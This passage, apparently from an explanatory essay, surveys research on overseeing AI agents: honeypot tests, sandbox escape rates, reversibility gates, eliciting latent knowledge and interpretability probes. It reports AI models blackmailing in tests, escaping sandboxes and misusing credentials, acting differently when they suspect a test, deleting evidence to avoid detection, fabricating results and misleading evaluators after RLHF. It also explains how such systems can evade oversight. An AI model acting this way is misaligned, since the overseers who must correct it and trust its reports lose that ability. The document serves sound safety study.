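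The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypot tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down temptations much like those in the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

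They matched that last result with examples that looked nothing like the test. In each one, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the model gives advice. This set contained only 3 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 85 million for the set of temptations. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, mattered a great deal. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%.

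In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories of AI systems behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through later training with rewards.

Training a model directly on tempting scenarios improved its behaviour elsewhere less than the newer kind of training did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the problem was solved. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind.

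These experiments mostly taught with examples rather than penalties, though Kutasov and colleagues say they have seen similar effects from rewards. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (earn high reward through behaviour its designers would reject) if its training encouraged that. They also cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action.

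Good behaviour in a honeypot is also weak evidence of which policy the model follows. After the advice training, the model in the blackmail scenario accepted its shutdown. Its stated reason was that people ought to shut down an AI that blackmails them to survive. This sounds as if the model has internalised its refusal to blackmail, but a model's stated reasons may not determine its choice.

Another Anthropic experiment comes close to reproducing the fork in the laboratory. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about the behaviour their developers intended, then trained them on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been given first. The examples alone did not determine what the models learned, but the result is also encouraging because it means developers can influence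 which values a model learns.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. *Teaching Claude Why* is consistent with this, since its most direct remedy generalised poorly and finding better ones took a lot of trial and error. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described new failures, in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

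### When the model suspects a test

Later in 2026 Anthropic measured how often its agents cross boundaries without permission. Agents often work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. The tests covered more than 1,700 scenarios. A second, sealed environment surrounded each sandbox, so the models could do no damage.

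Anthropic also published results when it released Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These results come from over 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by leaving the sandbox, and they count every scenario in which the model used credentials or files from outside it. The Siren figures for misuse are lower because they count only uses that are forbidden under any reasonable reading of the task.

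| Model | Used outside material (Help Net Security) | Misused it (Siren) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last three rows covers all the recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The improvement is large by either count. Anthropic had added examples of good conduct to the training data and relevant scenarios to the training with rewards. O'Rahilly said this could be a main reason for the improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). If those scenarios were close to the ones in Siren, the result may overstate how well the models behave elsewhere, as happened with Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail.

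The recent models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Much of this seems to happen because the models don't know the rules. *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that when the researchers described the sandbox and its rules in the instructions, the recent models went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Anthropic also reported in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

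The newer models also raised the possibility that they were being tested more often in their reasoning. Clubic reports that the four recent models did so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The researchers do not know whether the newer models' caution comes from their training or from this suspicion.

A rough calculation suggests that voiced suspicion of a test cannot fully explain the recent models' lower misuse rates. It assumes the extreme case, in which a model never misuses anything once it has mentioned a test. Mythos 5 mentioned one in at most 36% of scenarios, so all its misuse would fall in the remaining 64% or more, at a rate of up to 40%. If it had mentioned a test as often as Sonnet 5.5, only 33% of scenarios would have remained, and its overall misuse rate would have dropped from 25.8% to about 13%. The recent models'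 rates are 1.6% or below, so something else must have changed, unless they often suspect a test without mentioning it.

Suspecting a test may not even make a model more careful. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports O'Rahilly as saying that in other Anthropic experiments Claude seemed to respect limits better when it believed the situation was real. If so, test results would make the models look worse than they are. But a model that is less careful when it thinks it is being tested can mistake a real situation for a test. In 2026, a configuration error let three Claude models into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests.

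For these reasons it helps to measure separately whether models can recognise a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) do this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They have models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and check whether the models sabotage safety research. They also examine how readily and how well the models distinguish a test from real use.

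The Siren results are good evidence about everyday temptations, where an agent could finish its task faster by breaking a rule, but much weaker evidence about the fork. An agent that would gain 10 from a harmful action but lose 100 if punished will hold back whenever it thinks the chance of being tested and penalised is above 1 in 11. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1 in 100 chance is enough to deter it. Heavier penalties therefore deter such an agent more often in real use, but also make it less likely to reveal itself in a test.

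## What if the refusal comes too late?

An overseer can recognise a harmful action and still fail to prevent it. If the hospital agent tells the database to delete the patient records at two in the morning, the deletion might finish in four minutes. The engineer who reads the log at eight will see at once what went wrong, but the records will already be gone. A refusal helps only if it comes before the effect is permanent and a person or program can enforce it.

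When an agent needs prior approval, its command waits for the verdict, so a slow overseer usually causes only a delay. An overseer who monitors has to notice the action, judge it and stop it before the harm becomes irreversible. The network might have weeks to send back surplus gloves but only minutes to interrupt a deletion. When an agent publishes something, there may be no time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted a new training method on a public website despite instructions to share results only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it.

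### When any single mistake is cheap

Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* explains when a late refusal is good enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A bad decision then does little damage, and developers can use it to retrain the system before it makes many more.

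This would also mean the hospital agent's developers don't have to hope that lessons from a practice copy carry over to the live database. In a low-stakes setting, they can train the agent on the decisions it faces in its real work. When that work changes, the agent may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects this and the total harm stays small.

Christiano's formal version uses these quantities:

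- The system receives inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and answers with outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T], so T is the number of decisions.
- U[t](y) is the expected value of everything that follows if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would, doing what people want, at every later step.
- ρ (rho) is a limit on how much one decision can matter. For any two outputs y and y′ at the same step, U[t](y) and U[t](y′) differ by at most ρ.
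- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k.

The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within O(ρk√T). The O means "at most some fixed multiple of".

If each of the hospital agent's decisions puts £1,000 at risk and it makes 200 decisions before retraining, ρk is £200,000. That is the most damage the agent can do before its developers correct it. The table shows how the bound grows, assuming the fixed multiple is 1.

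| Decisions (T) | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible (ρT) | Bound (ρk√T) | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | £10 million | £20 million | £2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | £1 billion | £200 million | £200 |
| 100,000,000 | £100 billion | £2 billion | £20 |

When the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, the bound rises only tenfold, so the maximum loss per decision keeps shrinking. In the first row the bound is larger than the worst possible loss, so it is useless. It becomes useful only after k² decisions, here 40,000.

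If one decision can destroy everything, ρ is the whole value of the hospital network. The bound is then larger than the total possible loss, so even an agent that deleted all the records on its first day would stay within it.

Speed matters because k is measured in decisions, not days. At 4,000 actions a day, the hospital agent makes 200 decisions in 72 minutes. If its developers needed 30 days to retrain it, k would be 120,000 and ρk would be £120 million. Doubling the agent's speed, or running a second copy, would double both figures. People can switch an agent off much faster than they can retrain it, but first they have to notice that something is wrong.

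### Why the bound might hold

The argument for the bound counts each mistake once, at the step where the system makes it. U[t] already assumes aligned behaviour from the next step on, so the value after one decision equals the value before the next, if an aligned system were to make it:

U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t])

where y* is the aligned system's choice. The total loss is therefore the sum of the shortfalls U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all the steps. A standard result about gradient descent limits how fast such a sum can grow when training continues on each new case.

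The argument assumes an accurate objective, meaning that the training signal is right, on average, about the value of each decision. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute this value, since the best decision may depend on facts that come out years later, so he settles for matching the aligned system in expectation. The altered dosing table would violate even this weaker assumption. If the graders don't see the harm, every round of retraining teaches the agent to repeat it.

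The proof also needs convex losses. A loss is convex if its graph over the model's parameters is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. The graph for a neural network has many separate valleys, and Christiano offers only reasons to expect a similar result there. The first is that when gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it limits the aligned model as well as the unaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. The second is that any satisfactory alignment method must also explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the bound requires. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this picture, and he said he would change his mind if new ones were not. These expectations are reasonable, though the second depends on an alignment method that nobody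 has yet produced.

By assumption, the low-stakes setting also rules out an agent that waits for a chance to seize control. Christiano's definition requires that all the AI systems in the world together cannot quickly corrupt their training or take resources from people. He chose this condition to separate the problem of finding a good objective from that of catastrophes. He warns that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

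### When one mistake is too many

Most machine learning theory assumes that a learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. They take the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step and multiply these chances instead of adding them. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step looks excellent on average, but it has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

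Plaut and colleagues study an agent that cannot learn by trying things out but can ask a mentor, who shows it the right action before it acts. They prove that, in the worst case, such an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty.

They get a better result with two further assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern that a learner could pick up in a setting without catastrophes, and an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. The agent can then follow what it has learned in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, both its rate of asking and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor fall towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim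 and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do a useful job and whose actions change the situations they meet later. Its example of an irreparable error is a self-driving car crash, which no amount of good driving afterwards can make up for.

An agent can take reversible actions and let people correct them later, but it needs an answer before taking an irreversible action unless it has already learned that the action is safe. The difficulty is judging which actions are familiar. The commands to delete a folder of temporary files and a folder of patient files may differ by one word. If the agent has learned that deleting the temporary files is safe and treats the two commands as similar, it will delete the patient files without asking.

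### Asking only about critical actions

In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) proposed an early scheme for deciding when an agent should ask permission. If a household robot asks every 30 seconds while it cooks dinner, its owner might as well cook, so it should ask only about critical actions, which are those that could do serious harm.

A separate model gives each action a criticality between 0 and 1, which Spielberg and Azaria suggest estimating from the words of the command. A destructive verb applied to a valuable object scores high, so smashing a laptop is critical but smashing a banana is not. A dangerous substance such as detergent also scores high. The overall criticality can be the highest of these scores or a weighted sum. The model doesn't have to determine whether the action is actually harmful, which makes the task easier. It may flag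 adding detergent to the laundry as well as to a salad, and the owner can then approve the laundry.

To set the threshold for asking permission, the designers have several people label each action in a set by whether they would want the robot to ask first, and use the majority's answer. The designers then choose the highest threshold at which the robot still asks about, say, 95% of the actions that need permission.

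This means the robot carries out the other 5% without asking. If 20 of the hospital agent's daily actions needed permission, about one a day would run unchecked. The percentage also counts all misses equally, so a threshold that catches 19 unusual orders but misses one deletion scores the same as one that catches the deletion but misses one of the orders. For catastrophic actions, it would be better to set the threshold by the worst miss people could accept.

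Some critical actions can be described without any alarming words. Spielberg and Azaria give the example of putting the baby on the balcony, which is dangerous if it is freezing outside. They propose that the owner list people and objects so valuable that the robot must always ask before doing anything with them. The hospital network could list the patient records and their backups. That would stop the deletion even if the criticality model was wrong about it, but the list protects only what somebody thought to include.

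The idea has since reached commercial products. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an agent that asks the user to confirm before critical actions, partly because some mistakes are hard to reverse. However, an agent can't ask about a danger it hasn't noticed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports a handful of cases in which the model tried to change a setting for temporary files and wiped the user's whole home directory by mistake. A check in the harness does not depend on the agent noticing the danger.

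### Can anyone undo it?

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes by what it would take to reverse their effects, which is a narrower question than how harmful an action is. The table adds examples from the hospital network.

| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing has changed | Looking up a stock level | Act |
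| R1 | Restore a saved earlier state exactly | Editing an internal file with a full version history | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Reach an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ordering gloves that the supplier takes back for a fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who can log in to a system | Ask each time |
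| R4 | None | Emailing patient data to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

Exact restoration is possible only if someone saved the earlier state in full, the agent or its user has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure. Any tool the system does not recognise counts as R4, so a gap in the list leads to an unnecessary question rather than an unchecked action.

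The neat classes make the ratings look more certain than they are. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider might have been watching. People can therefore disagree even about whether an action is reversible, though a review by one co-author can't establish which ratings are right.

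Undoing an action can also do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which erased both edits. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but a person had to decide what to keep when both edits touched the same line. Similarly, if the hospital network restored its 2 a.m. backup at 10 a.m., it would lose eight hours of test results and prescriptions unless staff could recover them from somewhere else.

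Several other systems prepare for recovery. *Parallax* (2026) saves the state of a file or database before any destructive action, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending email. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment to an earlier point, but keeps a memory of what went wrong so that the agent can try something else.

Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can cause new harm if there is no record of what has already left the system. An agent restored to its state before a payment has no record of paying and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that demonstrated this double payment. There is also little evidence on how well recovery works under realistic conditions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers describe many rollback mechanisms but almost never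 measure whether they succeed.

### Stopping systems that outrun people

An overseer who needs 30 seconds for each command can judge 960 in an eight-hour day, less than a quarter of the number the hospital agent issues. The network could make the agent wait, since few stock orders are urgent. Waiting is harder to accept where delay is dangerous, as when a power grid has to react to a fault within seconds.

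Christiano expects many more settings of this kind. In the future he describes, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, do most financial trading and write most code. They make decisions quickly in fields that few people understand, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because good AI systems could keep bad ones in check. But a person's refusal would then work only if other AI systems carried it out. Developers would have to test the monitoring systems before relying on them to oversee irreversible actions.

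The law may also assume more control over agents than people have. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can bring them to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this may be impossible for agents. An automatic switch works only if its designers foresaw what should trip it, and a rollback works only if there is a safe state to return to. A person with a stop button can respond to problems the designers didn't foresee, but has to notice them in time. Stopping can also do harm. If somebody halts the hospital agent while it is moving patient records between two databases, both may be left incomplete.

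They also find that the Act requires providers to design the means of oversight and explain them to the organisations that use the system, but does not clearly oblige those organisations to put them in place. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Turning high stakes into low ones

A good reply is that whether a decision is high-stakes depends largely on its surroundings, which people can change without understanding the agent at all. The hospital network could hold every deleted record for 30 days before erasing it. It could also keep its backups where the agent has no permission to write, and try out each change to the dosing table in one hospital before the other eleven. The command to delete every patient record would then disrupt the network for a morning. In Christiano's terms, limited permissions and backups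 reduce ρ. A waiting period gives people time to catch a mistake while it is still easy to reverse.

These measures work best for data inside the organisation. A waiting period doesn't help once patient data has reached an outsider, and a saved copy of the old dosing table doesn't help a child who has already received the wrong dose. The limits also have to apply to all of an organisation's agents combined. A cap of £1,000 per order gives little protection if 500 agents can each place an order in the same minute.

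How much time this approach takes depends on how many actions still need approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate the hospital agent would need 32 approvals a day, which would take somebody about a quarter of an hour at 30 seconds each. Waghmare and Sufi found a much higher rate when they applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of harmless test tasks. They counted about 1.57 requests for approval per run, or 22% of all the agents' actions. For the hospital agent this would mean about 870 requests a day and more than seven hours of reading. Asking before every action that changes anything would have produced almost the same number of requests.

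The two figures differ partly because, under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an agent also asks about actions that people could reverse with some effort or expense. Nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were in software engineering, and Claude itself judged which were irreversible, looking at each action alone. The true share for a hospital could fall between the two figures or outside them.

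Refusing actions outright can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to undo a proposed series of actions before any of them runs. It scores each step from 0 for irreversible to 1 for fully reversible, with a score in between if undoing the step would incur, say, a cancellation fee. The gate refuses the whole series if any step scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on three kinds of customer service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations, and the largest gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings. The best model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and another model's retail score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure only task completion, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

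The gate in these tests could not refer actions to a person, but a hospital could send the refused ones to its staff. Reviewing them would take staff time, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that this kind of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, organisations will feel the most pressure to drop prior approval on long, complicated jobs, where an irreversible step is also easier to overlook.

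## Can a catastrophic action look harmless?

Suppose every change to the hospital network's dosing table now waits for the chief pharmacist's approval. She can take as long as she likes, and any change she rejects is not made. The agent proposes the altered dose for newborns with weak kidneys. She reads the proposal, mistakes it for a routine revision and approves it.

In 2016, Christiano described how developers might train an agent never to cause a catastrophe. They would search for situations, including imaginary ones, in which the agent behaves catastrophically, and penalise it there before it acts in the real world. A judge has to decide which behaviour is catastrophic, and if it mistakes a disaster for something harmless, the agent isn't penalised. Christiano thought a powerful system might do catastrophic things that look inoffensive to a person, so he wanted the judge to be a team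 of people and AI systems more capable than the agent. This sets a goal without saying how to reach it, and what the team needs depends on why a person would miss the harm.

### Why overseers miss harm

Sometimes the overseer lacks the expertise to recognize a harmful change, like a hospital manager reviewing an edit to the dosing table. The network can solve this by sending each change to someone who understands it, for as long as such a person exists.

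An expert may still lack a fact that the agent has. Suppose a supplier doubles the concentration of an injectable drug and announces this in an email that only the agent has read. The agent places the usual order, with the same product name and number of vials. If nobody notices the new label, nurses in twelve hospitals will draw up the usual volume and give every patient a double dose. More knowledge of pharmacology wouldn't help the pharmacist reviewing the order, who needs the agent to mention the new concentration.

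The information an overseer relies on can also be wrong. Suppose the agent asks to delete the old backups of the patient records, which the IT department allows whenever a newer backup exists. The status page shows that last night's backup succeeded, but the backup file is empty. The engineer on duty would never agree to delete the last good backup, but the request looks routine to her. The agent's explanation can mislead her in the same way, because she relies on it to learn about things she can't see for herself.

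This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, imagined someone testing ways to protect a network, using an imperfect attack detector to judge the results. One method stops no attacks but happens to make the detector report none, so the person concludes that it works and uses it more. An agent rewarded according to the same detector could also learn to favor that method.

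### Knowing what the agent knows

Informed oversight is meant to deal with facts that only the agent has. Shah and colleagues state the principle as two conditions, that the overseer knows everything the AI system "knew" when it produced its output and that she always endorses outputs correctly. If both hold, they argue, she can rule out misalignment, meaning harm that the system causes knowingly. For example, she could ask about a plan's main side effects. The system would either tell her or decide to hide them, and she would know about that decision.

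They use "know" very broadly, to cover anything that somebody could in principle predict from the system and its training, even if the system can't put it into words. They compare this to a person's unconscious biases. The broad definition helps with another case Dai raised, in which an agent isn't thinking about its overseer at all. It follows some unrelated line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in her judgement, and does so only because training rewarded the result. The overseer would find no plan to deceive her, so to detect the problem she would have to know what the training had rewarded.

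Informed oversight does not rule out accidents, because their cause lies outside the system. A pharmacist who knows everything the agent knows will stop the order if the agent has read the supplier's email about the new concentration, but can still approve it if the supplier told nobody. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that sees only the digital records may decide badly even if its aims are sound. They also imagine an AI system that designs a new compound without foreseeing its destructive properties.

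They doubt that a mistake alone would often cause severe harm. Safety engineering already guards against mistakes in dangerous industries, and defences against deliberate attackers should stop mistakes too. They make exceptions for military uses and for research that produces harmful new technologies. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. If scientists had not already warned of the danger, an AI system might have developed it without realising the risk. The action would then look harmless to everyone involved, and more honesty from the system would not help.

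Dai asked Christiano why an overseer couldn't avoid the problem by giving a low rating to any action whose rationale she can't follow. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects them all gives up much of what makes a capable agent useful, but if she accepts them because they have worked before, the agent may again know something she doesn't. He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" is a clear rule, because every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't. He asked how an overseer could penalise an action that is unacceptable for a reason she can't see.

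Dai suggested that the overseer imagine she had thought of the action herself and ask how much she would approve of it. She would sometimes approve of an action with bad effects she hadn't foreseen, but that would also happen if she made all the decisions. Christiano thought the cases differ because people usually know why their own sophisticated decisions should work, whereas training selects the agent's proposals for their ratings, and some may rate well only because the overseer misunderstands them.

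For the most dangerous actions, Dai's original rule still seems better than Christiano's reply suggests. The hospital network could refuse any change to the dosing table without a published source, and it would lose little. This would probably stop the altered dose for newborns. It would not stop the order for the drug or the deletion of the backups, because the overseer believes she understands both.

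### The diamond in the vault

The research problem of getting an AI system to reveal such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge. Its standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor, which takes a possible series of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast looks best to them.

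Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might end with the diamond gone and the camera still showing it on its pedestal. People would rate the predicted image highly. To predict that image correctly, the predictor must somehow have accounted for the camera no longer showing the real room. In the paper's sense, it has latent knowledge that the diamond is gone.

Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI system finds plans that fool them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there. If it honestly answered "no", people could reject the plan without knowing how anyone had tampered with the camera.

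Developers could train a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer questions in plain language using the predictor's internal calculations. People can check its answers only in simple cases, so developers would train it on those and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in the simple cases: a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has worked out into words, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and reports that. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled.

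If the people who check the answers ever make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes. If they never do, the two reporters earn the same reward and nobody can predict which one training will produce. The hospital's developers had the same problem, because an agent that never deletes patient records would earn the same reward as one that deletes them when no penalty would follow.

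Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. An honest answer in their sense is the one that the agent itself thinks most probable:

honest answer = argmaxᵧ P(Y = y | what the agent observes)

Here Y is the fact in question, for instance whether last night's backup is intact, and y is a possible answer. The undesirable alternative, which they call an evaluation simulator, gives the answer that the evaluator would think most probable:

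simulated answer = argmaxᵧ P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

Suppose the agent has seen that the backup file is empty, so it puts the probability that the backup is intact at 1%. The engineer has seen only the status page and puts it at 98%. An honest agent tells her the backup is not intact, while an evaluation simulator tells her it is.

The proof assumes that training selects agents only by how well they do on the training cases. If evaluators are right in all of those cases but would be wrong in some others, training may still produce the evaluation simulator. No method that gives feedback on behaviour alone can therefore guarantee an honest agent. If evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs perfectly by their standards is dishonest.

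These results are less bleak than the title suggests. "May" covers everything from very unlikely to nearly certain, and the theorem doesn't establish where in that range real systems fall. Real agents also don't score perfectly, so an honest one that loses a few points to its evaluators' mistakes could still come out of training. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That makes the problem easier than the one posed in 2021, since an AI system that understands drugs better than any pharmacologist may use concepts that nobody has words for.

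To solve the problem the theorem identifies, developers have to choose between agents based on something besides their answers, such as how they arrive at them. The Alignment Research Center, whose 2021 report introduced the diamond example, invited proposals of this kind and published counterexamples to them. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator says the diamond is safe whenever the video looks normal, so its answers should vary less than honest ones. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick an answer that fits the video, so its answers vary a lot without being honest.

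The center then tried another approach, outlined in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It aims to tell whether the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody will tamper with the camera. An alarm could go off when the model reaches its usual prediction through an unusual internal process, even if nobody can say what has gone wrong. In the hospital, this would be like noticing that the status page shows "complete" for a different reason than on every other night.

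### Reading knowledge from inside a model

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year. Nobody has solved the general problem since, and Friedl and colleagues don't offer a solution. But researchers have become much better at finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers.

Some methods only change how people question the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests them on models that withhold or deny certain facts, using topics where the researchers already knew the answers. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B had an honesty score of about 43% when asked directly. Having it complete a text instead raised the score to 63% and cut the share of responses containing lies from 37% to 17%. The higher score was still below the 94% of an uncensored model used for comparison.

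Other methods look at activations, the numbers inside a neural network while it processes a text. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a technique from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto shows a model a question with several candidate answers and uses its activations to identify which answer it recognises as correct. Balanced accuracy across eight models was 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and dropped when researchers had removed the knowledge.

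Such a test could show that the agent recognises the safe dose for a newborn but recommends a different one. But someone has to think to ask about that dose and include the right answer among the candidates. The pharmacist who approved the drug order had no reason to ask about its concentration.

A method that describes activations in ordinary language could reveal something the overseer had not thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

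Anthropic already uses this method to examine models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader, although neither its instructions nor its answers mentioned grading. In the second case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it should not have had and then deleted the evidence. The descriptions presented the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection. An overseer who saw only a command to delete some files might have thought the model was tidying up.

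Bazzani and Mossing also tested how much the descriptions add. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. They also gave it clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records", but the results varied a lot between training runs.

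The descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which an AI judge rewarded true ones, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. None of their changes made it easier to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. For now, a suspicious description is a good reason for the engineer to open the backup file and look, but it would be a poor basis for a verdict on its own.

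Developers can also damage these tools by training them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training an oracle on a model with a secret can leave it unable to detect the very concept it should reveal. The overseer then couldn't rely on the oracle to check her other tools. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers penalise an AI system in training whenever a monitor detects bad behaviour, the system may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

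### Can AI systems help the judge?

An overseer who has all the facts must still weigh them correctly, and ordinary training can make that harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people rate highly. People had a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long passages or programs it had written. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people it was right. They accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs.

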